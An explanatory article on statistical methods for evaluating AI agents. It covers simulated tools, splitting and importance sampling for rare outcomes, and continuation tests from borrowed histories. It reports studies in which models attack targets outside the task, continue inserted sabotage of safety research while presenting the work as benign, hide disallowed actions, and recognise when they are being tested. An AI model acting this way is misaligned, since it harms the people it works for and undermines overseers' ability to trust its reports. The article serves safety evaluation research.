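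OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 Codex tasks. Monitors flagged 34 of Astra's turns for such serious actions, 53% fewer than the 73 flagged for GPT-5.6 Sol. Treating the two counts as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 69% for the reduction. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain even before allowing for errors in the simulated tools.

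### What a discriminator can miss

A discriminator that does little better than guessing shows that most simulated runs look real, but not that rare behaviors occur at the right rate. Suppose the agent does something severe in one real run in 1,000, and the simulated tools never create the situation that leads to it, so the simulated rate is zero. Even a discriminator that recognized all of those real runs and guessed on the rest would lower the simulator's win rate only from 50% to 49.95%, a difference too small to detect with any practical number of comparisons.

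The agent may also behave differently if it notices that its tools are simulated. This seems to have been a minor problem in the chat study. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of runs from ordinary benchmarks.

The Codex results are less reassuring. In the simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so the simulated tools may not have caused the whole increase, and OpenAI therefore considers the win rate more informative. When tasks where either model showed such awareness were excluded, the comparison of serious actions changed little, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. This check only covers suspicions that the models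 put into words.

The UK's AI Security Institute had language models simulate every tool in a test of Astra. The agent had to solve difficult security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), it attacked targets outside the task, for instance by contributing malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. A test like this could hardly use real projects, but Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected the agent's actions, so the rate at which it would attack real targets may differ from 12%.

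### Realistic replies that change the ending

A simulated reply can look exactly like a real tool's output and still be false. Suppose the coding agent runs its test suite at step 31, and the simulator replies that all 212 tests passed when two would really have failed. The reply is plausible and correctly formatted, so a discriminator that can't run the tests has no basis for rejecting it. The agent then submits its fix instead of looking for the remaining bug. The continuation counts as a failure that a true reply might have prevented if the grader runs the tests on the real code, or as a success despite the bug if the grader only reads the transcript.

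The second case matters for many agents because simulated tools often leave no real final state to inspect. The flight-booking agent's database, for example, may consist only of the replies that the simulator has written so far. Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by having the simulator keep an explicit record of the state and update it after each action. The behaviors in OpenAI's study are easier to grade because they are mostly things the model writes or attempts, which appear in the transcript.

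Measures of simulated tools don't always test whether a reply is true. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to imitate environments, uses a grader to compare simulated replies with real ones. For data specific to a session or environment, the grader checks only whether the format is valid and the content reasonable. This is fair to a simulator without access to the real state, but the agent's next action may depend on such data. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats agreement with the real system's behavior as a test that goes beyond whether a task can run, and describes tests of perceived realism separately.

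Simulator errors can go in either direction. *GlobeBench* (2026) cites a finding from *EnvSimBench* (2026), another benchmark of simulated environments, that a simulator may invent a rule violation and block an action the real environment would have accepted. This would make a capable agent look worse, whereas a simulator that accepts an invalid request would make it look better. The two kinds of error might cancel out in the average over many prefixes, but the estimates for individual prefixes would still be wrong.

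Simulated tools often reproduce error messages poorly. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared tools simulated from documentation alone with tools simulated using records of how the real ones behave. The documentation-only tools gave generic errors that lacked the server's specific codes and formats. Using the records roughly tripled the similarity to real replies. An agent that receives a code meaning "rate limit exceeded" can wait and try again, while one that reads "request failed" may give up or look for a way around the restriction. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior, so a simulator whose tools always work would probably make an agent look safer than it is.

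One way to simulate outages is to show the simulator the original run, so that it can reproduce any outage that happened there. Over a random sample of runs, copied outages occur about as often as real ones, which is what estimating an average rate requires. But copying can bias an estimate of V(h) for a single run. Suppose the package server is down in 10% of cases, and the original run failed because it was down at step 40. If the simulator copies that outage into all 20 continuations from step 30, they estimate the chance of success given an outage, not the overall chance at step 30. An evaluator who wants V(h) should therefore hide from the simulator whatever happened by chance after the fork, but let it use facts that were already fixed by then, such as the contents of a file.

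### Errors over many calls

Small errors matter more in long runs. If each simulated reply has a 1% chance of a mistake that affects the rest of the run, and the mistakes are independent, the share of continuations without one is 0.99 to the power of the number of calls:

| Simulated calls | Continuations without such a mistake | Estimated V(h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.70 |
| 30 | 74% | 0.61 |
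| 100 | 37% | 0.48 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.37 |

The last column assumes that the true value is 0.70 and that a mistake halves the chance of success.

In practice, a simulator's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the simulator reports a file that doesn't exist, its later replies must either stay consistent with that file or contradict it, and either can mislead the agent. *EnvSimBench* cites earlier work in which language models predicted the results of programs less accurately as the number of interdependent state changes grew. But an agent that checks its work may notice a false reply and recover, especially if some of its commands run on real files. A container like the one in OpenAI's test stops many errors from building up, because each test run starts from the actual code rather than the simulator's account of it.

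OpenAI's results don't show how quickly errors grow as continuations get longer, since they cover one turn at a time and don't break the win rate down by number of calls. An evaluator can measure this on tasks where a full snapshot still exists, by running continuations from the same prefixes with real tools and with simulated ones. If the two success rates are close for forks near the end of a run but further apart for earlier forks, errors are probably accumulating, and the simulator is safe to use only for short continuations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring individual tool results as real or simulated, which could help find the calls where a simulation first goes wrong.

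## Rare outcomes reached stage by stage

The worst things an agent might do, such as deleting a customer's live database, may happen in fewer than one run in a thousand. If an evaluator only repeats full runs, with real or simulated tools, nearly all of them will end without the event.

If the event happens in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so n runs without an event show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 runs without an event, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs without an event. At $7.96 per run, as in the earlier Opus 5.5 example, those runs would cost about $240,000.

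An estimate of the event's rate is still imprecise if only one or two runs include the event. The relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the true rate p, is √((1 − p)/(pn)) for n runs. With 1,000 runs and a true rate of 1 in 1,000, it is about 100%, and there is a 37% chance that no run includes the event.

### Splitting the route into stages

Splitting copies the runs that have come partway to the rare outcome, so more of the budget goes to runs that might reach it. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) traces the idea to the 1950s, when Kahn and Harris (1951) used it to study particle transmission and Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth used it to study the shapes of long molecules.

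Take the earlier example of an agent that gets a database password and deletes a customer's data, but with three stages instead of two. In one run out of ten the agent reads a file containing the password to the live database. From there it logs in one time in ten, and once logged in it deletes customer data one time in ten. The overall rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Splitting estimates the three factors separately:

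1. Choose stages that every run must pass through on its way to the event, and a number of continuations, M, for each stage.
2. Start M runs from the beginning. Save the state of each run at the moment it first reaches stage one, here reading the password.
3. Draw M starting points at random from the saved states, allowing repeats. Continue from each with new random draws, and save the state whenever a run first reaches the next stage.
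4. Repeat step 3 until the next stage is the event itself.
5. Divide the number of runs that got through each stage by M, and multiply the results.

López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, use this procedure to estimate how often wireless networks fail and don't recover. They require that a run can resume from its saved state and that each continuation gets fresh randomness, the same conditions a single fork has to meet. They approximate the squared relative standard error as the sum, over the stages, of (1 − pₖ)/(pₖM), where pₖ is the chance of getting through stage k.

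With M = 333, the three stages take about 1,000 continuations in total, and about 33 runs get through each stage. The squared relative error is 3 × 0.9/(0.1 × 333) = 0.081, so the relative standard error is 28%. An evaluator would need about 12,300 full runs to get the same relative error, which would cost about $98,000 at $7.96 each. No continuation is longer than a full run, so the 1,000 continuations would cost at most $8,000, plus the cost of saving and restoring states.

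The number of stages matters less than one might expect. The table shows the formula's results for an event with a rate of 1 in 1,000, assuming 1,000 runs in total and equally difficult stages.

| Stages | Chance of passing each | Runs per stage | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full runs only) | 0.001 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 500 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 333 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 200 | 27% |
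| 10 | 0.50 | 100 | 32% |

Dengler, Budde and Carnevali warn in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) that with too few stages most runs fail to reach the target, while too many stages add a lot of overhead. If no run gets through a stage, the procedure ends and the estimate is zero. In the example, this almost never happens with 333 runs per stage, but it would happen about a third of the time with 20.

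An older version of splitting makes a fixed number of copies of every run that reaches a stage. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) describes both versions. With fixed copying, the estimate is the number of runs that reach the event, divided by the number of initial runs and by the number of copies made at each stage. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* cites a 1999 analysis by Glasserman and colleagues, which suggests keeping the expected number of runs steady from stage to stage. In the example, that means making ten copies of each run that reaches a stage. With twenty copies, the expected number of runs would double from one stage to the next, and with five it would halve. An evaluator who doesn't yet know the stage probabilities can't choose the right number of copies, so fixing M is usually easier.

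The evaluator can also stop some continuations early. If a login and a deletion take at least three more steps and the agent has two left, the run can no longer reach the event. Dengler and colleagues use elapsed simulation time in this way. Stopping early introduces no bias as long as the event is impossible from that point.

### When entry states differ

The 28% is based on the assumption that every state entering a stage has the same chance of reaching the next one. This is rarely true for an agent, because V(h) depends on everything in the prefix and the environment.

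Suppose that in a tenth of the states where the agent has read the password, the company's test database is also broken. The agent logs in to the live database 91% of the time from those states and 1% of the time from the others. The average is still 10%, but the estimate for the second stage now depends on how many of the 33 saved states happen to have a broken test database. The relative standard error of the final estimate rises from 28% to about 55%.

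Even with unlimited runs at the second and third stages, the relative error would stay at about 50%, so it is better to start with more full runs. Splitting the same budget into 600, 200 and 200 runs lowers the error to about 48%. All of these errors are well below the 100% for full runs alone.

*Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) analyzes this situation by keeping a separate count for each kind of state through which runs enter a stage. An evaluator can do the same for any difference between states that seems likely to matter, then check whether the result depends on one or two unusual states.

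The problem gets worse as copies are made from copies. After several stages, dozens of runs that reach the event may all descend from two or three of the original runs. Their final actions differ, but they share the early events that made the outcome possible, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent runs would. With only ten saved states in the example, there is a 35% chance that none has a broken test database. The estimate will then usually be about ten times too low, and the later stages will not reveal the error. The method is unbiased because occasional high estimates make up for many low ones, but a single estimate can still be far off.

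The evaluator should therefore report how many original runs the final events descend from. A safer way to estimate the error is to repeat the whole procedure several times from new initial runs and measure how much the results vary.

### Measuring progress

The evaluator can fix the stages in advance or let the runs determine them. Fixed stages have practical meanings, so they can help the evaluator choose safeguards. For example, if one in ten agents that read the password goes on to log in, a second login check might prevent most deletions. López and Azarbahram prefer fixed stages partly because they show where a system is vulnerable.

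Adaptive splitting needs a score for how close a run has come to the event. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), which applies the method to pricing financial derivatives, describes the basic loop. The evaluator makes a set of full runs and gives each one the highest score it reached. It then discards the lowest-scoring runs, which did not pass a cutoff, and replaces them with copies of better runs, each continuing from the point where the better run crossed the cutoff. The loop repeats with a higher cutoff.

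If the evaluator has 100 runs and replaces the ten lowest-scoring ones in each round, each round multiplies the estimate by 0.9. Reaching 1 in 1,000 takes about 66 rounds and 760 runs, most of them partial. With a perfect score, the relative standard error would be about 27%, close to the result for three fixed stages. Since the evaluator learns the cutoff only after the runs have finished, the system has to save a restorable state after every step. The score also has to be fine-grained. If it can take only the values "nothing", "has the password" and "logged in", most runs will be tied and the method becomes splitting with fixed stages again.

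According to Dengler and colleagues, the efficiency of splitting depends mainly on the choice of progress measure. The ideal score for a prefix would be the conditional probability of the event, which is V(h) with the event in place of success. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this score can't be computed exactly in practice, because the calculation has to sum over every possible continuation. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, can produce about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of just ten tokens. At the start of the run, the ideal score is the probability the evaluator wants to estimate. Training a model to predict the score doesn't solve the problem, because the model would need examples of an event that ordinary runs almost never produce.

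In practice, the score is a guess. A poor guess wastes runs because the evaluator keeps copying states that seem close to the event but aren't. With fixed stages, a poor guess doesn't bias the estimate as long as every route to the event passes through those stages. A faulty detector for an intermediate stage doesn't bias it either if its only mistakes are false alarms. For example, if the detector wrongly flags some runs as having read the password, a larger share of runs will pass the first stage and a smaller share of those will pass the second, but the product of the two shares stays the same.

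Missed routes are more serious. Suppose half of all deletions happen when the agent runs an old maintenance script that uses a stored password the agent never reads. Those runs never reach stage one, so the product of the stage probabilities is, on average, half the true rate. The evaluator will probably not notice, because there is about an 85% chance that none of the 333 initial runs ends in such a deletion. A broader stage, such as "has any way of changing live data", would include both routes.

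### Starting from prepared states

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied a related idea to agents in 2024 to evaluate dangerous capabilities. Their milestone method divides a task into ordered steps, estimates the chance of completing each step once the earlier ones are done, and multiplies the chances. Unlike splitting, it starts the agent at each milestone from a prepared state that includes a human-written solution to the earlier steps. The evaluator can therefore test step four even if the agent has never got past step one.

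In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested how well such products match the success rate of full runs. They chose ten tasks in which each step depends on the last, mainly from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. They used GPT-4o for most runs and GPT-3.5-turbo for the easier tasks. For each task they made 100 full runs and 100 runs per milestone. The milestone runs started from states in the agent's own runs that had passed the previous milestone, so their version was much closer to splitting than to the original method.

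The accuracy of the milestone method's estimates depended on what counted as success in a full run. When the agent had to submit the right value at every milestone, in order, the estimates agreed well with the true rates. Only one of the ten true rates fell outside its 97.5% interval, and there is about a 22% chance of at least one such miss even if the method is exactly right. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten fell outside, and the estimates were consistently too low.

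The error arose because the milestones didn't cover every way of succeeding. An agent can get the final answer right after a wrong intermediate submission, or do the steps in a different order. The cause can't be that a human prepared the starting states, because the agent had reached them itself. Højmark and colleagues expect larger errors on realistic tasks such as debugging a big codebase, where there are many valid places to begin. For a dangerous capability, an estimate that is too low does more harm than one that is too high.

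They also prove that the milestone estimate varies no more than the estimate from full runs, but their comparison uses as many runs for each milestone as for the whole task. When the total number of runs is the same, splitting can be less accurate for common outcomes. If a task has two milestones and the agent passes each half the time, 1,000 full runs estimate the success rate of 0.25 with a relative error of 5.5%, while 500 runs per milestone give 6.3%. Each milestone run is shorter, which may make up the difference, but splitting gives large gains only when the outcome is rare.

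GPT-4o is far weaker than current agents, so its success rates don't show how well current agents would do. The problem with missed routes remains, and probably gets worse as agents find more ways to do a task.

### What a record of failures supports

Often the agent fails every attempt at every milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask how much safety such a record demonstrates when the agent can later try many times. Their answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

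Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyze a result by Phuong and colleagues for "Implement paper", a task with four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten runs from every milestone. Phuong and colleagues had reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 for the chance that one complete trial succeeds. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues instead look for the largest number of attempts for which the record supports a total risk of at most 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt is one try at one milestone, so even a perfect run uses four.

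- **If every failure erases all progress**, the record supports up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185.
- **If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed**, the record supports only 10 attempts.

If an agent passes each milestone with probability 0.088, it still has a 2.5% chance of failing 40 times in a row. If each failure erases all progress, the agent must pass four milestones in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. Such a series could begin at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the chance of finishing is at most 166 × 0.00006, or just under 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the chance of getting them passes 1% at the eleventh attempt.

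If the agent saves its progress only once, after the second milestone, and returns to its last save point whenever it fails, the same counting method gives about 20 attempts instead of 169.

The gap widens with more attempts. To support a claim that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failed test runs if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they don't. Many agents are closer to the second case. A coding agent that has found a password still has it after a failed login, unless someone changes the password or resets the machine and the agent's memory.

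All of these numbers depend on what the paper calls the transport assumption, which is that whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone in real use is no higher than its chance from the prepared state. The tests don't check this. An agent that reached the second milestone by itself may have learned something along the way that the prepared state lacks. It may also improve from one attempt to the next, or find a route that skips a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that their guarantees don't hold in these cases.

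They also give an example in which an average over many tests hides the problem. Suppose a hidden factor is present in a share r of deployments, and every attempt succeeds when it is present and fails when it is absent. Tests from fresh prepared states will have a success rate of r at each of two milestones, and multiplying them gives r². But an agent that passes the first milestone must be in a deployment where the factor is present, so it always passes the second too, and the true risk is r. With r = 0.01, the product is 1 in 10,000, but the true risk is 1 in 100.

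In the same example, much of the safety claim depends on the assumption. Forty failures in a row are compatible with a hidden factor that is present 8.8% of the time, in which case one trial of the four-milestone task could succeed with a probability of 8.8%, instead of the 0.006% that multiplication gives. Without some limit on hidden common causes, ten failures at each of four milestones are no better evidence than 40 failed full runs.

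Splitting can avoid this error because its second stage starts from states that runs have reached. In the example, all of those states contain the hidden factor, so every continuation succeeds and the estimate is r × 1. This works only if the saved state includes the factor. It would include a weak password setting inside the sandbox, but not the behavior of an outside server that day.

### Changing the model instead of the starting point

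Importance sampling reaches rare events from the beginning of the run. The evaluator alters the model so that it produces the event more often, and then corrects for the change by giving each event a weight:

weight = probability of the run under the original model / probability under the altered model.

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the runs that include the event, divided by the total number of runs. If the altered model produces the event in one run out of ten, and those runs have an average weight of 0.00001, the original model's rate is about one in a million.

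In principle this suits agents well, because the environment responds to a given action the same way whichever model took it. The environment's probabilities therefore cancel out of the weight, and the evaluator needs only the two models' token probabilities.

The estimate is only accurate if the weights are right, however. Phuong and colleagues proposed another method, expert best-of-N, for tasks on which the milestone method fails. A human expert goes through several possible next actions, from most to least probable under the model, and picks the first that would make progress. If that is the i-th option, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). Højmark and colleagues point out that this factor is at most 1/2, even when almost anything the agent might do would help. A task with ten easy steps would therefore get an estimate below 1 in 1,000, even if the agent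 nearly always solves it. In their tests, the method's estimates were consistently too low and correlated only weakly with the true success rates.

Yang and colleagues compute the weights exactly and focus on finding a good altered model. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, adjusts the model's parameters to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The penalty grows when a few samples start to hold most of the total weight. Training uses a substitute signal that rises as outputs get closer to the event, so it doesn't need examples of the event.

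They tested the method on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma-2 model (about 2.6 billion), using more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Each event concerned text that the model generates from a fixed prompt, and each had an independently estimated reference probability. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the compute for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. These estimates are imprecise, but plain sampling with 128 samples would nearly always give zero.

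Long runs are harder because a run's weight is a product of one factor per token, so small differences build up. Suppose the factors typically differ from 1 by 5% and vary independently. The weights will typically vary by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction after 100 tokens, but by a factor of about 150 after 10,000 tokens, which is a modest length for an agent's run. A few runs would then dominate the estimate. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* adds that importance sampling can do worse than plain sampling when there are several likely routes to the event, because the altered model may produce one route too often and the others too rarely. Importance sampling also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside evaluators of commercial models seldom have.

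### Tests on language models so far

Other recent work on rare outputs has used small models or defined the event narrowly. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use adaptive splitting, but they copy and vary the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). They estimate how often a random input makes one particular token the model's most likely next token. The rates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and the models have one, two or four layers.

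When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the splitting method beat the best existing method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the existing method could score better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release may reasonably prefer that tendency. The splitting estimates also depend on a statistical model of which activations normally occur, so any error in that model affects them.

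*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the progress score from labelled examples of normal and failed cases. The paper applies the method to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, in a simulated population of users where at least one in 1,000 is an attacker. The method scores the internal states of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that checks text for safety. Its estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates had a margin of error of about 28%, so the true accuracy is unknown. The method also assumes that the evaluator already has failures to learn from.

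In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) come closest to forking a run. They start with a finished story by TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. At each step, they cut the story at some point, have the model write a new ending, and use a rule to accept or reject the new version. This gradually moves the stories towards unusual ones, such as those that are very hard to read. They then correct for this shift to recover how often the model normally writes such stories. Because each step changes only part of the current story, the method can have trouble finding unusual stories that are very different from the current one. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own test events, it found none with a probability below about 1 in 100,000.

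None of these experiments involved an agent using tools over many steps, and no published study appears to have used splitting to estimate a rare outcome of full agent episodes. Højmark and colleagues came closest in a 2024 experiment that continued runs from states the agent had reached, but the outcomes they studied were common enough to measure with 100 full runs. They recommended that evaluators adopt methods from rare-event sampling.

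Current systems can restore most command-line environments within seconds, so saving the states is now easier than defining stages that cover every important route or showing that the result is right. An outcome with a rate of about 1 in 100 would make a good first test, because 10,000 full runs can measure it with a relative error of about 10%. Splitting with two equally difficult stages and 500 runs per stage should have a relative error of about 19%, which is precise enough to detect if the stages had missed half of the routes.

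## Starting from a history the agent did not produce

Splitting can only continue from states the agent has reached, and some situations are so rare that no affordable number of runs will include them. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent would carry on with sabotage it had begun may never see it begin. Another model or a person can then write the beginning. The evaluator puts this text into the agent's context as if the agent had produced it, and lets the agent continue. A history of this kind is a borrowed prefix, in contrast to the on-policy prefixes that the agent produces itself. (Prepared milestone states, with their human-written solutions to the earlier steps, are borrowed prefixes too.)

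### How often the agent would get there

Continuations from a borrowed prefix estimate the chance of an outcome once the agent is there. They give no information about how often the agent would get there. The contribution of a prefix h to the overall rate of the outcome is the product

P(h) × V(h),

where P(h) is the probability that the agent reaches h in a full run and V(h) is the chance of the harmful outcome from h. Suppose an agent would reach a half-finished act of sabotage once in 100,000 runs, and would continue it 7% of the time. This adds 0.7 cases per million runs. If the agent got there once in 1,000 runs, the same 7% would add 70 cases per million, and if it never got there, it would add none.

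An agent has almost no chance of producing any particular long text word for word, so P(h) has to refer to a whole class of prefixes, such as all those in which the agent has begun to sabotage its task. V(h) then has to be an average over that class, weighted by how often the agent would produce each prefix. When the prefixes are borrowed, the evaluator chooses their proportions. Suppose half of them contain subtle sabotage, which the agent continues 12% of the time, and half contain blatant sabotage, which it continues 2% of the time. The average is 7%, but if nine tenths of the agent's own sabotage would be subtle, the correct average is 11%.

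The reaching probability is often the harder factor to estimate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives an idea of how rare a different kind of misbehavior is. In internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognize as disallowed, and then tried to conceal them, in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. Automated monitoring of coding sessions found clear cover-ups in fewer than 1 in a million, and none by the final version. Anthropic warns that the rate may be higher where a cover-up is a more obvious option.

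A few hundred full runs can't measure rates this low. If an agent begins no sabotage in 300 runs, the true rate could still be 1%. With a continuation rate of 7%, there could be up to 700 cases per million runs, a thousand times the figure in the first example.

### The sabotage continuation evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) uses borrowed prefixes. It covers pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model acts as a research agent inside an AI company and has to complete a whole task without human help. The 297 scenarios in the full set differ in the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatens the model's continued operation.

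In the unprompted test, the agent starts each task itself. The continuation test works differently:

1. A separate model writes realistic trajectories in which the agent's reasoning and actions show an intent to sabotage the research.
2. UK AISI cuts these trajectories off at various points.
3. The tested model receives what is left as its own task history, and continues from there.
4. Language-model graders, backed by human review, assess whether it actively continues the sabotage or points out and corrects the earlier problems.

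| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Actively continued sabotage | Reasoning and output disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | none | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 0% | – |

The last column covers only cases in which the model continued the sabotage and the borrowed history included reasoning about it. In 65% of these, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work to the user as benign, and UK AISI doesn't know why.

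The system card reports the same rates from an unnamed external tester, and adds that an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases. Anthropic writes that it is disappointed by how susceptible the tested version was to this kind of inserted text, but considers the weakness fairly narrow.

A rate of 7% is an average over many prefixes. It could mean that Mythos Preview has a 7% chance of continuing from each prefix, or that it always continues from 7% of them and never from the rest. These two cases need different remedies, and only repeated continuations from the same prefix could distinguish them. Small differences between models also take many runs to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 7% and 3%, an evaluator needs about 460 independent continuations from each model.

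Even if a model never continues the sabotage, it can drop it without mentioning it and leave a corrupted dataset in place. Failing to mention earlier misbehavior was common in a closely related test in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 500 transcripts of agents doing things like stealing model weights or sabotaging research, and refined them until another model judged them realistic. They cut each transcript just before one of its later misaligned messages and had the tested model write a single continuation. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misbehavior in about 94% of cases, and Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model, in about 58%. But most models acknowledged the earlier wrongdoing in fewer than 10% of cases, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, did so in about 48%.

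### Reasons to run the test anyway

If the tested models almost never begin sabotage, it isn't obvious why their behavior halfway through it matters. UK AISI accepts that the models may never be in that position in real use, and calls this evidence less direct than that from the unprompted test, but gives two reasons for collecting it.

When several models share a research environment, one may inherit a task that another has begun to sabotage, and the successor should notice and correct this. The probability of reaching such a state then depends on the other agents as well. If an older model sabotages one task in 1,000 and hands over a tenth of those, a successor that continues the sabotage 7% of the time adds 7 cases per million of the older model's tasks, even if it never begins any sabotage itself.

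The other reason is that a model that continues sabotage might also be more likely to begin it in situations the unprompted scenarios don't cover. UK AISI says the relationship is unclear and still under study. The four models provide no evidence of a link, because none began sabotage, whatever their continuation rate.

Experiments with less serious misbehavior support the concern about inherited work. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed them to favor the environment. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini kept almost perfectly to the profit goal. The researchers then had the other models take over one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the goal, and continue it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly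 moved further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

All these takeovers began from the same run, so the results might differ with another history. In a second environment, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room queue, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The experiments do show that an agent's good record in its own runs doesn't guarantee good behavior after a handover.

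In these tests, the earlier work appears as the agent's own previous turns. In practice, an agent might instead receive another agent's files and a summary, clearly labelled as someone else's, and might check them more carefully. An evaluator studying inherited work should therefore hand it over in the form the real system uses.

### When the model recognizes a test

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. If Mythos Preview had recognized the test in 30% of continuations and never continued the sabotage in those, its measured rate of 7% would mean a rate of 10% in the other continuations. The measured rate could also be too high, if a model continued the sabotage because it thought the situation was a harmless exercise.

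*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways UK AISI measures whether models recognize that they are being tested, as used in an earlier round of unprompted tests. To measure how often models bring this up themselves, the researchers use a language model to search the transcripts for any mention of being tested, and people review what it flags. To measure whether models can recognize a test when asked, the researchers have them compare or classify transcripts of real and simulated work.

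A model might recognize a test because few real users ask for anything like its task, or because the simulated environment has flaws. To test the effect of the environment alone, Souly and colleagues took tasks from UK AISI's use of Claude Code and reran them in the simulation. Most of the models did no better than chance at telling the original runs from the simulated ones, and the best was right 62% of the time. The actual sabotage test scenarios were easier to recognize.

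A different generator produced the transcripts for the continuation test. In the April 2026 round, the models recognized its output with 68 to 80% accuracy, about the same as the 66 to 78% for the simulation used in the unprompted test. The last column of the table shows each model's accuracy at distinguishing real sessions from ordinary tasks reproduced with the continuation test's generator. Guessing would give 50% if both kinds were equally common.

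| Model | Mentioned a test in unprompted scenarios | Mentioned a test in continuations | Told real sessions from reproduced ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 12% | 2.2% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0.5% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 3.9% | 68% |

Opus 4.6 almost never mentioned a test, yet when asked, it recognized this generator's output more often than Sonnet 4.6 or Mythos Preview did. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it believed the situation was real. The figures also don't show whether recognition affected behavior. Opus 4.6 had the highest recognition rate and the lowest continuation rate, but Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest recognition rate and still continued less often than Mythos Preview.

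Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion caused by the task does less damage than suspicion caused by the environment. The same task would presumably make the model suspicious in real use too, so its behavior in the test would still be representative. Real use doesn't have the simulation's flaws, so a model made suspicious by them may behave differently in the test.

### When the model recognizes borrowed text

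A model may also detect that it didn't write its supposed history. It can do so only from the text, because a language model has no memory between calls, and identical contexts lead to the same probabilities whoever wrote them. A borrowed prefix may have an unfamiliar style, reasoning in an unusual place, or choices the agent would never make. Its V(h) may therefore differ from that of the prefixes the agent would have written in the same situation.

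Wang and colleagues measured this kind of recognition in their continuation test. After each continuation, they asked the model whether it had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. Those answers were all correct, but the test had no comparison group because the researchers had no transcripts of Opus 4.5 behaving so badly. A model that answered "not me" whenever a transcript showed bad behavior could get the same score.

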